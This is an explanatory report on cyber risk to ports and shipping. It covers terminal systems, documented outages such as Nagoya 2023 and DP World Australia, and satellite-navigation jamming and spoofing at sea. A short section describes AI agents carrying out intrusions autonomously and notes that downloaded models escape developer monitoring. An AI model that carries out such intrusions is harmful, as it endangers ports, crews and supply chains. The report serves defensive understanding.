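# AI-enabled cyberattacks on ports, shipping and maritime logistics

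## Which computer systems do ports, ships and freight companies depend on?

Ports, ships and freight companies use software to book cargo, track it and, increasingly, move it. An intruder who disrupts this software can delay food, fuel or medicine far from the harbour, as more than 80 per cent of traded goods travel by sea. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) put the volume at 12.3 billion tonnes for 2025, according to *Maritime trade stagnates amid geopolitical uncertainty* (Global Issues, 2026), a UN News report on the agency's annual shipping review. Criminals and states have repeatedly caused such disruption over the past decade, and AI models that can carry out long tasks on a computer may make it easier.

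Different organisations run these systems. In a typical European port, the port authority looks after the quays, basins and roads and lets the terminals to private operators, who run the cranes and their software. Customs, shipping lines, railways and road hauliers each have their own systems. Drougkas, Sarri and colleagues (2019) mapped this arrangement in *Port Cybersecurity*, a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, using questionnaires from 13 port authorities and one national agency. They warned that both the systems and their owners differ between ports, so a container's journey follows a common pattern but varies considerably from port to port.

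### One container's journey

A manufacturer that sells a container of machine parts overseas will often hire a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport and paperwork for the cargo's owner. The forwarder's software holds the booking with the shipping line, the container's number and the customs documents. A haulier then books a time for its truck at the terminal. If the forwarder's software fails at this point, the container can be stuck even when the terminal is working normally, because it has no place on a ship and no customs documents.

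Carriers, customs, forwarders and terminals exchange cargo documents through a shared platform called a port community system. According to Drougkas and colleagues, these platforms carry ships' expected arrivals, crew lists, declarations of dangerous goods, the contents and location of each container, and customs declarations. Some ports split the work between two systems. At Le Havre, a private company runs a separate cargo community system for freight, while Rotterdam and Amsterdam share one platform that does both jobs. If a platform fails, everyone else in the port lacks the information they need to move cargo.

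At the terminal gate, cameras read the truck's number plate, and scanners read the driver's badge and the container's markings. The gate system compares these with the booking to ensure that the truck is dropping off or picking up the right container, according to *Conventional and Automated Container Terminal Configurations*, part of the textbook *Port Economics, Management and Policy*. If the system can't make the comparison, the terminal has to either let trucks through without this check or stop them, which soon causes a queue on the public road.

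Inside the terminal, software called the terminal operating system (TOS) records where each container is and assigns work to cranes, trucks and gates. The port operator DP World says in *Terminal Operating System* that such software tracks the yard in real time, plans the order in which cranes load and unload a ship, manages trucks entering and leaving, and connects to customs and logistics platforms. The order matters because containers are stacked, so a crane can reach a box at the bottom only after moving the ones above it. A good plan minimizes these extra moves.

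Small industrial computers inside cranes control the motors. In a conventional terminal, a driver sits in the crane's cab and takes work orders from the terminal operating system (TOS) on a screen. In an automated terminal, cranes stack containers without a driver on board, and driverless vehicles carry the containers between the stacks and the quay. If the TOS goes down, a conventional terminal has more to fall back on than an automated one, because its drivers can still lift a container if somebody can work out which one.

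As a ship approaches, port staff use a berth management system to assign it a place at the quay, and a vessel traffic service monitors the approaches by radar. Officers on the bridge rely on several electronic aids, according to *Cybersecurity in Maritime Transport Systems*, a 2025 review by Cichocki and Wójcik from Gdynia Maritime University. Satellite positioning (GNSS, which includes the American GPS) gives the ship's position. The electronic chart display, or ECDIS, combines that position with sea charts and helps officers plan a route. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts the ship's identity, position and course by radio so that other ships can avoid it. Radar works independently of these systems, which is one reason officers can cross-check them.

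An attacker can interfere with the radio signals a ship receives without breaking into its computers. Jamming drowns out a signal, so the receiver shows no position or an obviously unreliable one. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the receiver shows a position that looks normal but is wrong.

Below deck, other computers control the engine, the generators, and the pumps and valves that keep the ship level. A satellite link connects the ship to its owner's office and the next port, and carries weather forecasts, chart updates, maintenance records and the crew's private messages. A ship can sail without the link but will have trouble arriving smoothly, because international rules have required the electronic exchange of standard arrival information since April 2019, as Drougkas and colleagues note.

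At the destination the steps run in reverse, except that customs must also release the container before it can leave. The cranes unload it and the TOS records its new place in the yard. The terminal receives the customs release as a message, usually through the port community system, and the gate lets the buyer's truck take the container only after that message arrives. Without a release, nobody may legally collect the cargo, even if the cranes are working and the roads are clear.

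### Office computers and machine controllers

Engineers divide this equipment into information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT). IT is office and business computing, such as email, billing, booking and databases. OT is computers that sense or move physical things, such as the controls for cranes, engines and valves. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that "interact with the physical environment" or manage devices that do.

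A terminal needs both operational technology (OT), which moves its equipment, and information technology (IT), which stores its information, and some systems combine the two. The barrier at a terminal gate is OT because it moves, while the database of truck bookings behind it is IT. Drougkas and colleagues list the terminal operating system (TOS) as IT, but its instructions set the cranes to work.

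An intruder can halt a port without tampering with its machinery. *Ports Under Siege* (King, 2025), an article in the trade magazine Breakbulk, quotes Austin Reid of the risk consultancy ABS Consulting as saying that most attacks hit IT first. Gates, scheduling and inventory depend on IT networks, and when these fail the terminal can no longer account accurately for its cargo. The cranes still work, but staff don't know which cargo to lift, where to put it, or whether customs has cleared it. Reid adds that operators often shut down their operational technology (OT) as a precaution, to keep the attack from spreading. Some of the standstill after an attack therefore results from the operator's own, usually sensible, decision.

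When systems are down, staff can still run a gate, terminal or ship manually, using paper, radio and their own judgement, but the work is slow. After a 2021 attack on Transnet, South Africa's state-owned port operator, workers handled about three containers an hour by hand, King reports. The gap between manual and normal working has probably widened as ports have rebuilt their operations around software. *Maritime Port Supply Chain Resilience* (2025), a review of research on the subject, cites a study of Rotterdam in which the port community system, networked tracking and data analysis together cut vehicle idle time by 25 per cent and improved yard efficiency by 30 per cent. Those gains come from a single, very advanced port, but they help explain why operators accept the dependence, since the software saves money every day and seldom fails.

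### What an intrusion can damage

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that sets rules for shipping, describes cyber risk in its *Guidelines on Maritime Cyber Risk Management* in terms of information or systems being "corrupted, lost or compromised". Security specialists call roughly the same harms loss of integrity, availability and confidentiality.

Loss of availability means that people cannot use a system or its data when they need to. The clearest example is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts data so that criminals can demand payment. If ransomware encrypts a terminal's TOS database, the containers are still there, but the terminal has no usable list of them. Jamming also causes a loss of availability, because the ship's receiver loses its signal.

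Loss of integrity means that records or readings are wrong, as when an electronic chart shows a spoofed position or a yard record lists a container in a slot that holds a different one. Staff may act on a false reading for hours, whereas they notice a blank screen at once. On a ship, acting on a false reading can have physical consequences.

In a breach of confidentiality, an unauthorized person reads the data, but the data stay correct and available. A thief who obtains a terminal's cargo list can pick out the valuable containers. Trucks and cranes run as usual, and the terminal may never find out.

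One intrusion can cause several kinds of harm. In 2023 a criminal attack on a Wisconsin shipyard stopped production for several days, and the owner later confirmed that the personal data of 16,769 people had leaked, according to Cichocki and Wójcik. Pete Rucinski of the British consultancy Assure Technical told King that the teams looking after these systems have different priorities, with IT putting confidentiality first and OT putting uptime first, and that weaknesses go unaddressed in the gap between them.

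### Who attacks, and what they want

Most attacks come from criminals who want money. Ports and shipping companies suit them because every hour of delay costs the victim money. *Maritime Port Digitization and Systemic Cyber Risk*, a short paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls ports highly likely to pay ransoms quickly but gives no payment figures. Chris Wolski, a maritime security consultant whom King interviewed, says the criminals think in terms of return on investment and move on when a target has decent defences. By Cichocki and Wójcik's account, ransomware made up 42 per cent of the incidents in the US Coast Guard's cyber report for 2023 and about 25 per cent in the one for 2024. These are one country's recorded incidents, so the fall may not hold elsewhere.

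Smugglers need the port to keep working, because their drugs or weapons travel through it in shipping containers. Traffickers have hacked computer systems to find out where a container is and when it will move, notably at Antwerp. Published lists of incidents probably undercount these attacks, because a successful one doesn't disrupt operations.

States want cargo records because they show what a country buys and where its army sends equipment. CSIS notes that these records can give early warning of military plans. In a crisis, a state might also want to slow an opponent's ports, either to gain leverage short of open war or to hinder troop movements. Wolski considers states the most worrying group because they have patience and money.

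Hacktivists attack for a political cause and want attention. They usually flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. A pro-Russian group did this to Dutch ports in June 2023, and Amsterdam's port website was unreachable for about an hour. Such attacks make headlines but rarely reach the systems that handle cargo. CSIS argues that ports could tempt hacktivists to try for more visible damage. This is plausible, but the hacktivist cases that Cichocki and Wójcik describe are attacks on websites.

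It can be hard for outsiders to tell these groups apart because an attacker's tools are poor evidence of the motive. NotPetya, the software that crippled the shipping line Maersk in 2017, looked like ransomware, but investigators attributed it to Russian military intelligence.

### Three parts AI can play

The AI models that matter most here are programs trained on very large amounts of text and computer code. They can answer questions, write software and look for flaws in it. An AI agent is such a model connected to software tools, so it can plan and take a series of actions itself, whereas a chatbot only gives advice for a person to act on. The agent runs a command, reads the result, chooses the next step and continues until it finishes the task or stops without finishing.

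A human intruder can choose the victim and carry out the attack while using an AI model to draft a convincing email, translate a manual or repair a faulty program. The important quantity in such cases is uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. Researchers can measure uplift by giving the same task to two groups, only one of which has the model. A skilled intruder may gain little except speed, while a beginner may manage something they couldn't do before.

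An AI agent can also carry out most or all of the steps of an intrusion itself. Researchers test how far agents get in a cyber range, a simulated network for safely testing attack or defence. Real cases will often fall somewhere between help and autonomy, with a person picking the target and approving a few decisions while the agent does the rest. Reports of "AI attacks" frequently leave out how much the AI did on its own. This affects what a defender should expect, because an agent can work through the night and attack many victims at once, unlike a person with a chatbot.

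Both kinds of evaluation are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. Developers respond to the results with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, screening its inputs and outputs with smaller programs called classifiers, checking who holds an account, and monitoring for misuse. Safeguards work best while the model runs on the developer's own computers. Once a developer publishes a model for download, users can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't check accounts or monitor use.

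In the remaining case, AI is the target. A port may use image recognition to read number plates or a learned model to plan the yard, and Cichocki and Wójcik expect autonomous ships to need AI that can manage the whole vessel. An attacker can feed false data to such a component without using AI, causing a loss of integrity like any other. In an interview with King, Yannick Herrebaut, who is responsible for cyber resilience at the Port of Antwerp-Bruges, named the two main weak points as start-ups that sell AI-powered services without basic security controls and old software in the equipment that runs cranes and engines. A chatbot developer's safeguards against misuse address neither problem, and the port has to deal with both itself.

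## What has happened when port terminals lost their systems?

In July 2023, ransomware stopped the terminal operating system (TOS) at Nagoya, Japan's largest port by cargo, for two and a half days. Five container terminals there share the system. The incident has the fullest public record of any port software outage, and most of the detail comes from *コンテナターミナルにおける情報セキュリティ対策等検討委員会 取りまとめ*, the final report of an expert committee that Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) set up afterwards. Other operators have published much less, and for some incidents the attacker, the cause or both remain undisclosed.

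### Nagoya, July 2023

At about 06:30 on 4 July, staff noticed that the system had stopped. An hour later its printer produced a ransom note. At 10:30 the harbour transport association, which runs the system, decided to make recovery its top priority. By early afternoon engineers had established that the ransomware had encrypted all eight physical machines and every virtual server on them (computers simulated in software, several of which can share one machine). By noon on 5 July the association had rebuilt all 45 virtual servers from backups.

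At that point the port was just under halfway through its stoppage. A scan found malicious software on the rebuilt servers because the backups were also infected, and removing it took until 07:15 on 6 July. Two parts of the restored system then failed to exchange data, which added another seven hours. Finally, staff had to check the restored records against the containers in the yard. The first terminal reopened at 15:00 and the last at 18:15, 59 hours and 45 minutes after the failure.

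The terminals shut their gates, so trucks could neither deliver nor collect containers, but dockers kept loading and unloading ships from printed instructions. Lloyd's List's *Japan’s largest port Nagoya gradually resumes operation after hacker attack* reported at the time that the port could not load or unload containers, but the ministry's later account is more reliable on this because its committee interviewed the association. The ministry counted 37 delayed ships, with the longest delay about a day, and found that no ship skipped Nagoya. It estimated that the closure delayed about 20,000 inbound and outbound containers. Toyota paused work at four sites in the region, according to press reports that the ministry cites.

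The harbour association blamed the ransomware group LockBit, according to a Kyodo report cited in Industrial Cyber's *Operations at Japan’s Port of Nagoya resume, after probable LockBit ransomware attack*. The ministry's committee did not name an attacker. It thought the intruders had probably come in through a remote maintenance connection, but it couldn't prove this because the ransomware had encrypted the logs and the recovery work had destroyed other evidence. The committee still praised the decision to restore systems first and credited it for the short stoppage. Ports have only hours to choose between restoring quickly and preserving evidence, and a port that restores quickly may never learn how the intruder got in.

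Some of the lost time was avoidable. The association had a continuity plan for natural disasters but none for a system failure. In the first hours it called its software suppliers and the police, but it did not call a cybersecurity specialist.

### DP World Australia, November 2023

Four months after attackers stopped the system at Nagoya, DP World Australia disrupted its own systems in response to an intrusion. On Friday 10 November 2023 its staff noticed suspicious traffic in the corporate network, and DP World says an unknown third party had gained access. The company cut its internet connection, which shut the intruder out but also left key port systems unable to work normally, as it acknowledged in a statement reported by the Australian broadcaster SBS.

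DP World handles about 40 per cent of the goods entering and leaving Australia. After a cyberattack, trucks couldn't move containers in or out of its terminals in Brisbane, Fremantle, Melbourne and Sydney over a weekend, according to ASIS International's *Cyberattack Disrupts Operations at Four Australian Ports* (2023). Work resumed at 9 a.m. on Monday, after overnight tests. Brisbane and Fremantle handled imports and exports that day, but Sydney and Melbourne handled only imports, a freight industry representative said in Port Technology's *DP World Australia hit by cyberattack*. The representative knew of one exporter with 300 containers stuck.

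DP World later said that it had found no ransomware, but that the intruder had accessed files containing personal details of current and former employees. Maritime Professional's *DP World Says Hackers Stole Australian Ports Employee Data* (2023), which reported the statement, does not describe the perpetrators.

DP World's precautionary shutdown closed its Australian gates for about as long as a successful ransomware attack closed Nagoya's. Nobody can say what the intruder would have done with more time, so the similar length of the closures doesn't show that DP World overreacted. DP World's engineers also had working systems to test on Sunday night, while Nagoya's had to rebuild theirs from backups and then clean them.

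### North Carolina and Seattle

The most recent case is also one of the least explained. On Tuesday 4 August 2026, North Carolina Ports, a state authority, lost its IT systems at the seaports of Wilmington and Morehead City and at its inland container yard in Charlotte. In *Cyberattack on North Carolina Ports ‘contained’ as Coast Guard, state officials investigate*, Greig quotes a spokesperson who said the system was "hacked by an outside actor or group". The authority brought in the Coast Guard, two state departments and an outside forensics team. It declined to tell Greig whether the attack involved ransomware.

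The gates opened late on Wednesday, at 8 a.m., with a warning of delays, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cyberattack Slows Operations at North Carolina’s Three Ports*. By then the authority said it had contained the breach. The gates soon returned to normal hours, but staff were still processing cargo by hand.

CyberScoop's *Coast Guard says it is monitoring cyberattack that disrupted North Carolina’s ports* noted that, as of Friday 7 August, the authority had not disclosed the kind of attack, which systems it hit, or whether it had affected ships, cranes or trains. Antipov (2026), in *Кибератака на порты в США может замедлить поставки для 70% промышленности страны*, written for a Russian security news site, reports that ships ran on schedule throughout. That would be consistent with what happened at Nagoya, but the report is second-hand. In November, Constantin (2026), in *Hackers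 hit America’s biggest oil export port thousands of times a day*, gave no new information about the attacker or the cause.

The Port of Seattle, which runs the city's airport as well as harbour property, has disclosed far more about its attack. It detected the attack on 24 August 2024, took systems offline, and later named the Rhysida ransomware group as responsible. Most of the public disruption was at the airport, where check-in systems and display boards failed and flights ran late. The port refused to pay the ransom, although the group threatened to publish stolen data, according to the security news site BleepingComputer. The breach exposed the data of about 90,000 people.

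More than a year later, an internal audit, Port of Seattle's *Recovery Effort* (2025), examined how the port's Maritime Division had coped. The division looks after cruise ships, marinas, fishing boats and a grain terminal, so the audit doesn't show how a container yard would cope. The division's revenue records survived almost intact. At Fishermen's Terminal, for example, staff walk the docks twice a day and write down which boats are moored. They kept doing this during the outage and typed their notes into the computer system when it came back several months later.

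The office work suffered more. With the accounting system down, bills went out late. To pay people on time, the payroll team repeated everyone's last pay packet, then tracked hours in spreadsheets, which led to a long list of errors. Underpaid staff had their money by mid-November, overpaid staff had to agree repayments, and payroll was fully back to normal only in early 2025. In a small sample that included ten hourly employees, the auditors found no problems serious enough to report.

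### Two older and murkier cases

Between 2011 and 2013, drug traffickers hid cocaine and heroin in legitimate cargo shipped through Antwerp and hired hackers to break into the computers of companies at the port. They used the stolen data to locate the containers and send their own drivers to collect them before the real owners did. The hacking did not stop operations, and the companies noticed it because whole containers were disappearing. Police and Europol made the case public in 2013, and most of the detail comes from them.

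A cyberattack hit Shahid Rajaee, Iran's main container port, in May 2020. The Washington Post reported that month that the computers directing ships, trucks and cargo had failed, that trucks had queued for miles on the approach roads, and that unnamed officials believed Israel was responsible. Iran's ports authority said the attackers had damaged only some private operators' systems. CSIS states that Israel was responsible but gives no evidence. There is little public information about the attack, and the general cause of the failure has never been disclosed.

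### Did the intruders reach the machinery?

The cases divide by what the intruder touched, and the public evidence points mostly to office computers and servers.

| Case | Attacker | What stopped | Length of stoppage | Did the intruder reach OT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp, 2011–13 | Hackers working for drug traffickers | Nothing | None | No sign of it |
| Shahid Rajaee, May 2020 | Reportedly Israel | Truck and ship traffic | Days, by press accounts | Undisclosed |
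| Nagoya, July 2023 | Reportedly LockBit | TOS and gates at five terminals | Just under 60 hours | No sign of it |
| DP World Australia, November 2023 | Unknown | Truck access at four terminals | About three days | No sign of it; the company disconnected itself |
| Port of Seattle, August 2024 | Rhysida | Airport systems, billing, payroll | Months for some office systems | No sign of it |
| North Carolina Ports, August 2026 | Unknown | Normal gate processing | One late opening, then days of manual work | Undisclosed |

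The lack of any sign of crane damage does not prove there was none, because operators choose what to publish and Nagoya lost most of the logs that could have settled the question. Still, crane damage is not needed to explain the stoppages at Nagoya and in Australia. The ransomware at Nagoya encrypted the terminal operating system (TOS) servers, and DP World took its own systems offline.

The US Coast Guard described a ransomware attack, reported by the trade publication Security Magazine, that began when an employee at an unnamed cargo facility opened a malicious link in an email. The ransomware encrypted files on the office network, then spread to the industrial systems that monitor and control cargo transfer. The facility lost its cameras, its door controls and its ability to monitor the transfer process, and needed more than 30 hours to recover.

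That outage was about half as long as Nagoya's, so an attack that reaches OT doesn't necessarily cause a longer stoppage, but it may leave a port with no safe way to work. A terminal that loses an IT system such as its container list tends to be able to carry on slowly from a printout, and the worst likely result is a misplaced box. When operators lose the instruments for a process that moves cargo, carrying on may be dangerous, and the sensible course is to stop. One anonymous facility is weak evidence for a general rule, but the reasoning holds for any process that people can't watch directly.

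### Why the gate fails first

The shutdowns at Nagoya and in Australia disrupted trucks much more than ships. *Oz ports shrug off cyberattack* (Lewis, 2023) cites data from the tracking firm Project44 in which the Australian shutdown had little effect on how long ships spent at berth in Brisbane, Melbourne and Sydney. Sydney's berthing times reached a recent high, so the shutdown may have had some effect there.

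An outage that didn't involve an attack followed much the same pattern. In May 2024 a software fault at a supplier took down a server at South Carolina's ports. The port authority's running bulletin, SC Ports (2024), shows that the terminals were closed to trucks all day on Monday 20 May. Cranes were working ships again by 11 a.m. on Tuesday, but the gates didn't open until 2.30 that afternoon. By then the authority had announced and missed five opening times, so drivers sent to meet any of them would have found the gates closed.

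How well a port can work on paper depends on the number of decisions its staff must make. The Japanese ministry's committee compares a port authority's system for ship arrivals with a terminal operating system (TOS). The arrivals system handles one ship at a time, so clerks can process the few cases on paper if they have planned for it. A TOS handles every container separately. The quay and the gate differ in a similar way. A ship's cargo comes with a plan that the crew and dockers can print and work through in order. At the gate, each driver wants one particular box out of thousands, and for every truck somebody has to confirm who the driver is, whether customs has released the box and where it stands.

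### What paper and radio achieved

Manual fallback worked at Nagoya partly because the port happened to still employ people who had handled cargo before the system existed. Those workers will retire, and the committee doubted that ports could realistically prepare to do all their work by hand. At the marina in Seattle, the notebooks worked because staff already used them every day. Transnet in South Africa seems to have had neither advantage, since it managed only three containers an hour by hand in 2021, though a big container terminal is much harder to run by hand than a marina.

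A port can practise working without its systems. Constantin reports that Corpus Christi in Texas, the largest American gateway for crude oil exports, has plans to fall back on radios and paper. Practice would help most with the jobs that people now rarely do by hand, which at a container port are those at the gate and in the yard.

Manual work also leaves a second backlog, of records, because staff must enter everything that happened during the outage before the system can be trusted again. According to MLIT's *コンテナターミナルにおける情報セキュリティ対策等検討委員会の設置と進捗* (2023), an earlier progress report, the Nagoya system was restored at 07:30 on 6 July, but each terminal could reopen its gates only after finishing this data entry. The gates stayed shut for at least another seven and a half hours. In Seattle, the equivalent job was payroll, which took months.

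### Why a three-day outage lasts nearly two weeks

A short system failure can cause a longer disruption because of the backlog it leaves. Suppose a hypothetical terminal normally handles 2,000 truck moves a day, a move being one container dropped off or collected. Its systems fail, and for three days staff working by hand manage 800 moves a day, 40 per cent of the usual number. The backlog grows by 1,200 moves a day, so 3,600 are waiting after three days.

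Once the systems come back, the terminal can handle 2,400 moves a day, 20 per cent more than normal, but 2,000 new trucks still arrive daily. That leaves capacity for only 400 moves a day from the backlog, so clearing all 3,600 takes nine days. Including the three-day outage, hauliers face disruption for twelve days.

The same sum works for any terminal. If the outage lasts *d* days, the terminal loses a share *L* of its normal moves, and it can run a share *s* above normal afterwards, then

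clearing time = *d* × *L* ÷ *s*

which here is 3 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 9 days. Spare capacity matters as much as the length of the outage. With 10 per cent to spare the same terminal needs eighteen days, and with 40 per cent it needs four and a half. Better manual working helps too. If staff could manage 70 per cent by hand, the backlog would halve and so would the tail.

Waiting time is even more lopsided, with three quarters of it coming after the operator has announced that its systems are working again. The queue grows from nothing to 3,600 moves over three days and shrinks back over nine, so an average of 1,800 moves are waiting in both periods. That adds up to 5,400 days of waiting during the outage and 16,200 after it. Ending the outage a day sooner would cut total waiting by more than half, from 21,600 days to 9,600, because a two-day outage leaves a backlog of 2,400 moves, which clears in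 six days.

The calculation leaves out some factors that would worsen the disruption and others that would ease it. Ships keep unloading while the gates are shut, so the yard fills up. Taller stacks require more extra crane moves, so the terminal may lose its spare capacity just when it needs it. But some owners will send their cargo through another port, and a terminal can extend its gate hours.

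DP World Australia's recovery allows a rough check of this calculation. The company told the trade publication DCN that it had cleared the whole backlog of 30,137 containers by 20 November, seven days after work resumed following a three-day closure. As expected, clearing the backlog took more than twice as long as the closure itself, but it was much faster than 20 per cent spare capacity would allow. At that rate, a complete three-day closure would take fifteen days to clear. Doing it in seven implies that the terminals ran about 43 per cent above normal demand for a week.

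They may not have had to work that hard. The closure covered a weekend, when fewer trucks would probably have come anyway. The backlog figure is also hard to reconcile with the number of containers expected to leave after reopening. Industrial Cyber's *Operations at DP World Australia resume* quotes the home affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, as expecting about 5,000 to leave the four terminals on the first day. Three lost days at that rate come to 15,000 containers, half the backlog the company reported. Its count may have included exports waiting to come in, or boxes that would have been in the yard even without the closure. The Australian case supports the form of the calculation but can't establish the numbers in it.

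South Carolina gives a better idea of spare capacity in practice. On two mornings after the fault, the main Charleston terminals opened their gates at 3 a.m. instead of 5 a.m., adding about 17 per cent to a twelve-hour day, close to the figure in the illustration. The terminals had lost roughly 19 gate hours in the closure, even after counting the extra hours they stayed open on the Tuesday. Making that up at two extra hours a day would have taken almost ten days, but the authority announced early opening at those terminals for only two. Either the terminals had spare capacity in their normal hours, or some trucks were still catching up the following week.

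## Can ships at sea be attacked through their networks or navigation signals?

Ships at sea are attacked in both ways, but attacks on navigation signals are better documented. Interference with satellite positioning is now routine in several seas, and analysts have linked it to at least one large grounding. Intrusions into a ship's own computers are rarer and much harder to confirm. In August 2026, American officers boarded two tankers in the Gulf of Mexico because of suspected intrusions, and more than three months later the authorities still haven't published how far the intruders got.

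Interference with navigation signals and intrusion into a ship's network are different problems for a crew, though press reports often call both "ship hacking". Someone who interferes with a radio signal works from outside the ship with a transmitter in range, and usually affects every ship in the area at once. The interference ends when the ship sails out of range. An intruder in the ship's network can stay for the whole voyage, and crews on other ships nearby notice nothing.

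### When the position is wrong

A satellite positioning (GNSS) receiver calculates a ship's position from the timing of very faint radio signals. On a modern bridge, that position feeds the electronic chart (ECDIS), the ship's own AIS broadcasts and often the autopilot. A wrong position therefore appears in several systems, and agreement between the chart and the AIS doesn't show that it is correct, because both get it from the same receiver.

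Jamming is easier to spot than spoofing because the receiver usually sounds an alarm, so officers know they have to navigate by other means. Spoofing may set off no alarm. In June 2017, more than 20 ships near Novorossiysk, on Russia's Black Sea coast, received positions that put them at an inland airport. One ship was over 25 nautical miles from the airport, and its receiver still rated the false position as accurate, according to a blog post, *The Tanker Cyberattacks and the Exposed Merchant Fleet*.

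A crew would easily recognize a false position that put the ship at an airport, but one that is off by a mile or two at sea is harder to catch. Crews have four old methods for doing so. Radar measures the distance to a headland or buoy without using satellites, so if the radar's coastline doesn't line up with the chart's, one of them is wrong. An officer can take compass bearings of two landmarks and see where the lines cross on the chart. The echo sounder gives the depth under the keel, which should roughly match the charted depth. The crew can also use dead reckoning, which estimates the position from the last reliable one using the ship's heading, speed and time elapsed.

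Dead reckoning works well only if officers do it often. Suppose a ship is heading east at 12 knots and its officers fix its position by radar at noon. At 12:30 it should be 6 nautical miles further east. An unexpected current of 2 knots could have carried it at most 1 mile from that spot, so if the receiver shows a position 4 miles away, the receiver's position is wrong. If the officers wait until 15:00 to compare, the same current could have carried the ship 6 miles, which is enough to explain a 4-mile gap.

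Radar, landmarks and the echo sounder are most useful for checking a ship's position near the coast, where a wrong position is most likely to put the ship aground. In mid-ocean the crew has fewer ways to check, but the risk of hitting something is also lower. The weak point is the officer's attention, because each check takes a few minutes and an officer who has seen accurate satellite positions for years may not see a reason to make it.

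### Ships that aren't there

AIS relies on every ship to broadcast its true position, so false broadcasts can mislead other ships. A ship whose GNSS receiver is being spoofed will broadcast a false position without its crew knowing. Someone may also broadcast false data on purpose, to hide a ship or make a nonexistent one appear.

On the bridge, false AIS data can look like a ship in an impossible place, a ship that jumps, or a ship where the officer sees only water. Radar is the best check because it detects the steel hull itself, regardless of what the crew broadcasts. An AIS symbol with no radar echo is suspect, as is a radar echo with no AIS symbol, though small boats and warships often produce the latter legitimately.

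False tracks are harder to spot from shore, because traders, insurers and navies follow ships through AIS and don't have a radar near each one. In late November 2026 an Iranian tanker with no earlier track signalled that it had sailed past the American blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. The route was so unlikely that analysts questioned the signal, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. A false track like this may do little harm to ships nearby, but it can mislead a government trying to enforce a blockade.

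| What goes wrong | What the crew notices | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS jamming | An alarm, or a position that freezes or wanders | The alarm; radar and bearings then supply a position |
| GNSS spoofing | Often nothing | Radar, bearings, depth or dead reckoning disagree with the chart |
| False AIS data | A ship in an odd place, or one that nobody can see | No radar echo at that spot |
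| Loss of the satellite link | No email, telephone or data | The silence; the ship can still use its radios |
| Tampering with machinery readings | Numbers that don't fit how the engine sounds or behaves | Gauges on the machinery and engineers' own rounds |

### A grounding and a collision

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and salvors needed about five weeks to refloat it. The ship-tracking company Windward attributed the grounding to suspected GPS jamming, because the ship's broadcast position had jumped in ways that no ship can move. The jumps are good evidence of interference but weaker evidence that it caused the grounding, because the tracking data doesn't show what the officers were looking at or whether they compared the chart with the radar and the echo sounder. An investigator would need the ship's voyage recorder and the crew's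 testimony to settle that.

Interference with navigation signals around the Strait of Hormuz rose sharply when Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025. Windward counted about 970 affected ships a day. On 17 June two tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided in the Gulf of Oman just outside the strait and caught fire, and the UAE's coastguard took 24 people off the Adalynn. Many people suspected interference because public tracking data had shown the Front Eagle on land in Iran two days earlier. In a preliminary explanation, the UAE's energy ministry instead blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

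Both explanations may be right. An officer can misjudge another ship's course because the screen is unreliable, and a crowded strait at night leaves little time to work out which instrument to trust. But roughly a thousand ships a day were sailing through the same interference, and almost all of them avoided an accident. On that record, interference makes an accident more likely but doesn't usually sink or strand a carefully navigated ship.

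The interference returned on a larger scale with the war of 2026, when Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships in the region in a single day. Disruption to merchant ships is often a side effect of militaries jamming satellite navigation to throw off drones, according to gCaptain's *US Coast Guard and FBI Conduct Cyberattack Probes on Tankers* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

### The VL Prosperity

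The same report traces the voyage of the VL Prosperity, the Liberian-flagged supertanker at the centre of the best-known case of suspected intrusion. In late July 2026 the ship took on nearly 2 million barrels of Saudi oil at Sidi Kerir, on Egypt's Mediterranean coast, then sailed west past Gibraltar for Texas.

The first public account came from Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency, which reported on 20 August that the ship had suffered "a major cyberattack" in the Strait of Gibraltar and had lost its communications for 30 hours. Mehr quoted an unnamed crew member as saying that the hackers had also entered the engine-room systems and tampered with the engine's cooling, speed, and fuel and oil supply. These details appear in gCaptain's *Authorities Investigating Cyber Breaches Aboard Two U.S.-Bound Ships* (2026), a Reuters report.

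The next day a joint team boarded the ship in the Gulf of Mexico. According to Greig (2026), in *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by 'foreign cyber actors'*, the team included Coast Guard law enforcement officers and cyber specialists, a vessel inspector, and members of the FBI's Cyber Action Team. The Coast Guard confirmed the boarding only in mid-September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. The agency said the crew had cooperated and there were indications that "foreign cyber actors" had compromised the ship's network.

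The Coast Guard and the FBI also said there were currently "no reports of operational disruptions", danger to the crew or harm to the environment. This is hard to reconcile with the Iranian account of a tampered engine. It is also slightly at odds with the loss of communications, which ABC News' *Coast Guard, FBI investigating after 2 oil tankers bound for US hit* (2026) confirmed through its own sources, who said it lasted more than 30 hours. The agencies may not count a lost satellite link as an operational disruption, since a tanker can cross an ocean without one. They may also have meant only that nothing was wrong by the time they spoke.

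HMM Ocean Service, the ship's South Korean manager, told Bloomberg that the Coast Guard had cleared the ship for normal operations and that the company was waiting for the final report. In early October the ship was still at anchor off Galveston.

By then the American account had changed. Unnamed officials said investigators had found evidence that hackers gained temporary access to the ship's propulsion system, according to gCaptain's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026), another Bloomberg report. The officials did not yet know how the hackers got in, how long they stayed or what they could have controlled. The FBI declined to answer questions and repeated its earlier statement.

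Access to a system does not always mean control of it. A person who can read an engine's temperature may be unable to change its speed, and the officials didn't say which kind of access they meant. Bleiberg, Miller and Gallagher reported in *米国、世界の船舶約20隻に対するサイバー脅威を追跡* that an official at CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, had said in September that hackers did not appear to have gained control of any ship. That statement and the officials' claim of access can both be true. The table lists the source of each claim.

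| Claim about the VL Prosperity | Who made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Someone compromised the ship's network | Coast Guard and FBI | On the record, as "indications" |
| The ship lost communications for about 30 hours | Mehr; ABC News sources | Two accounts, neither official |
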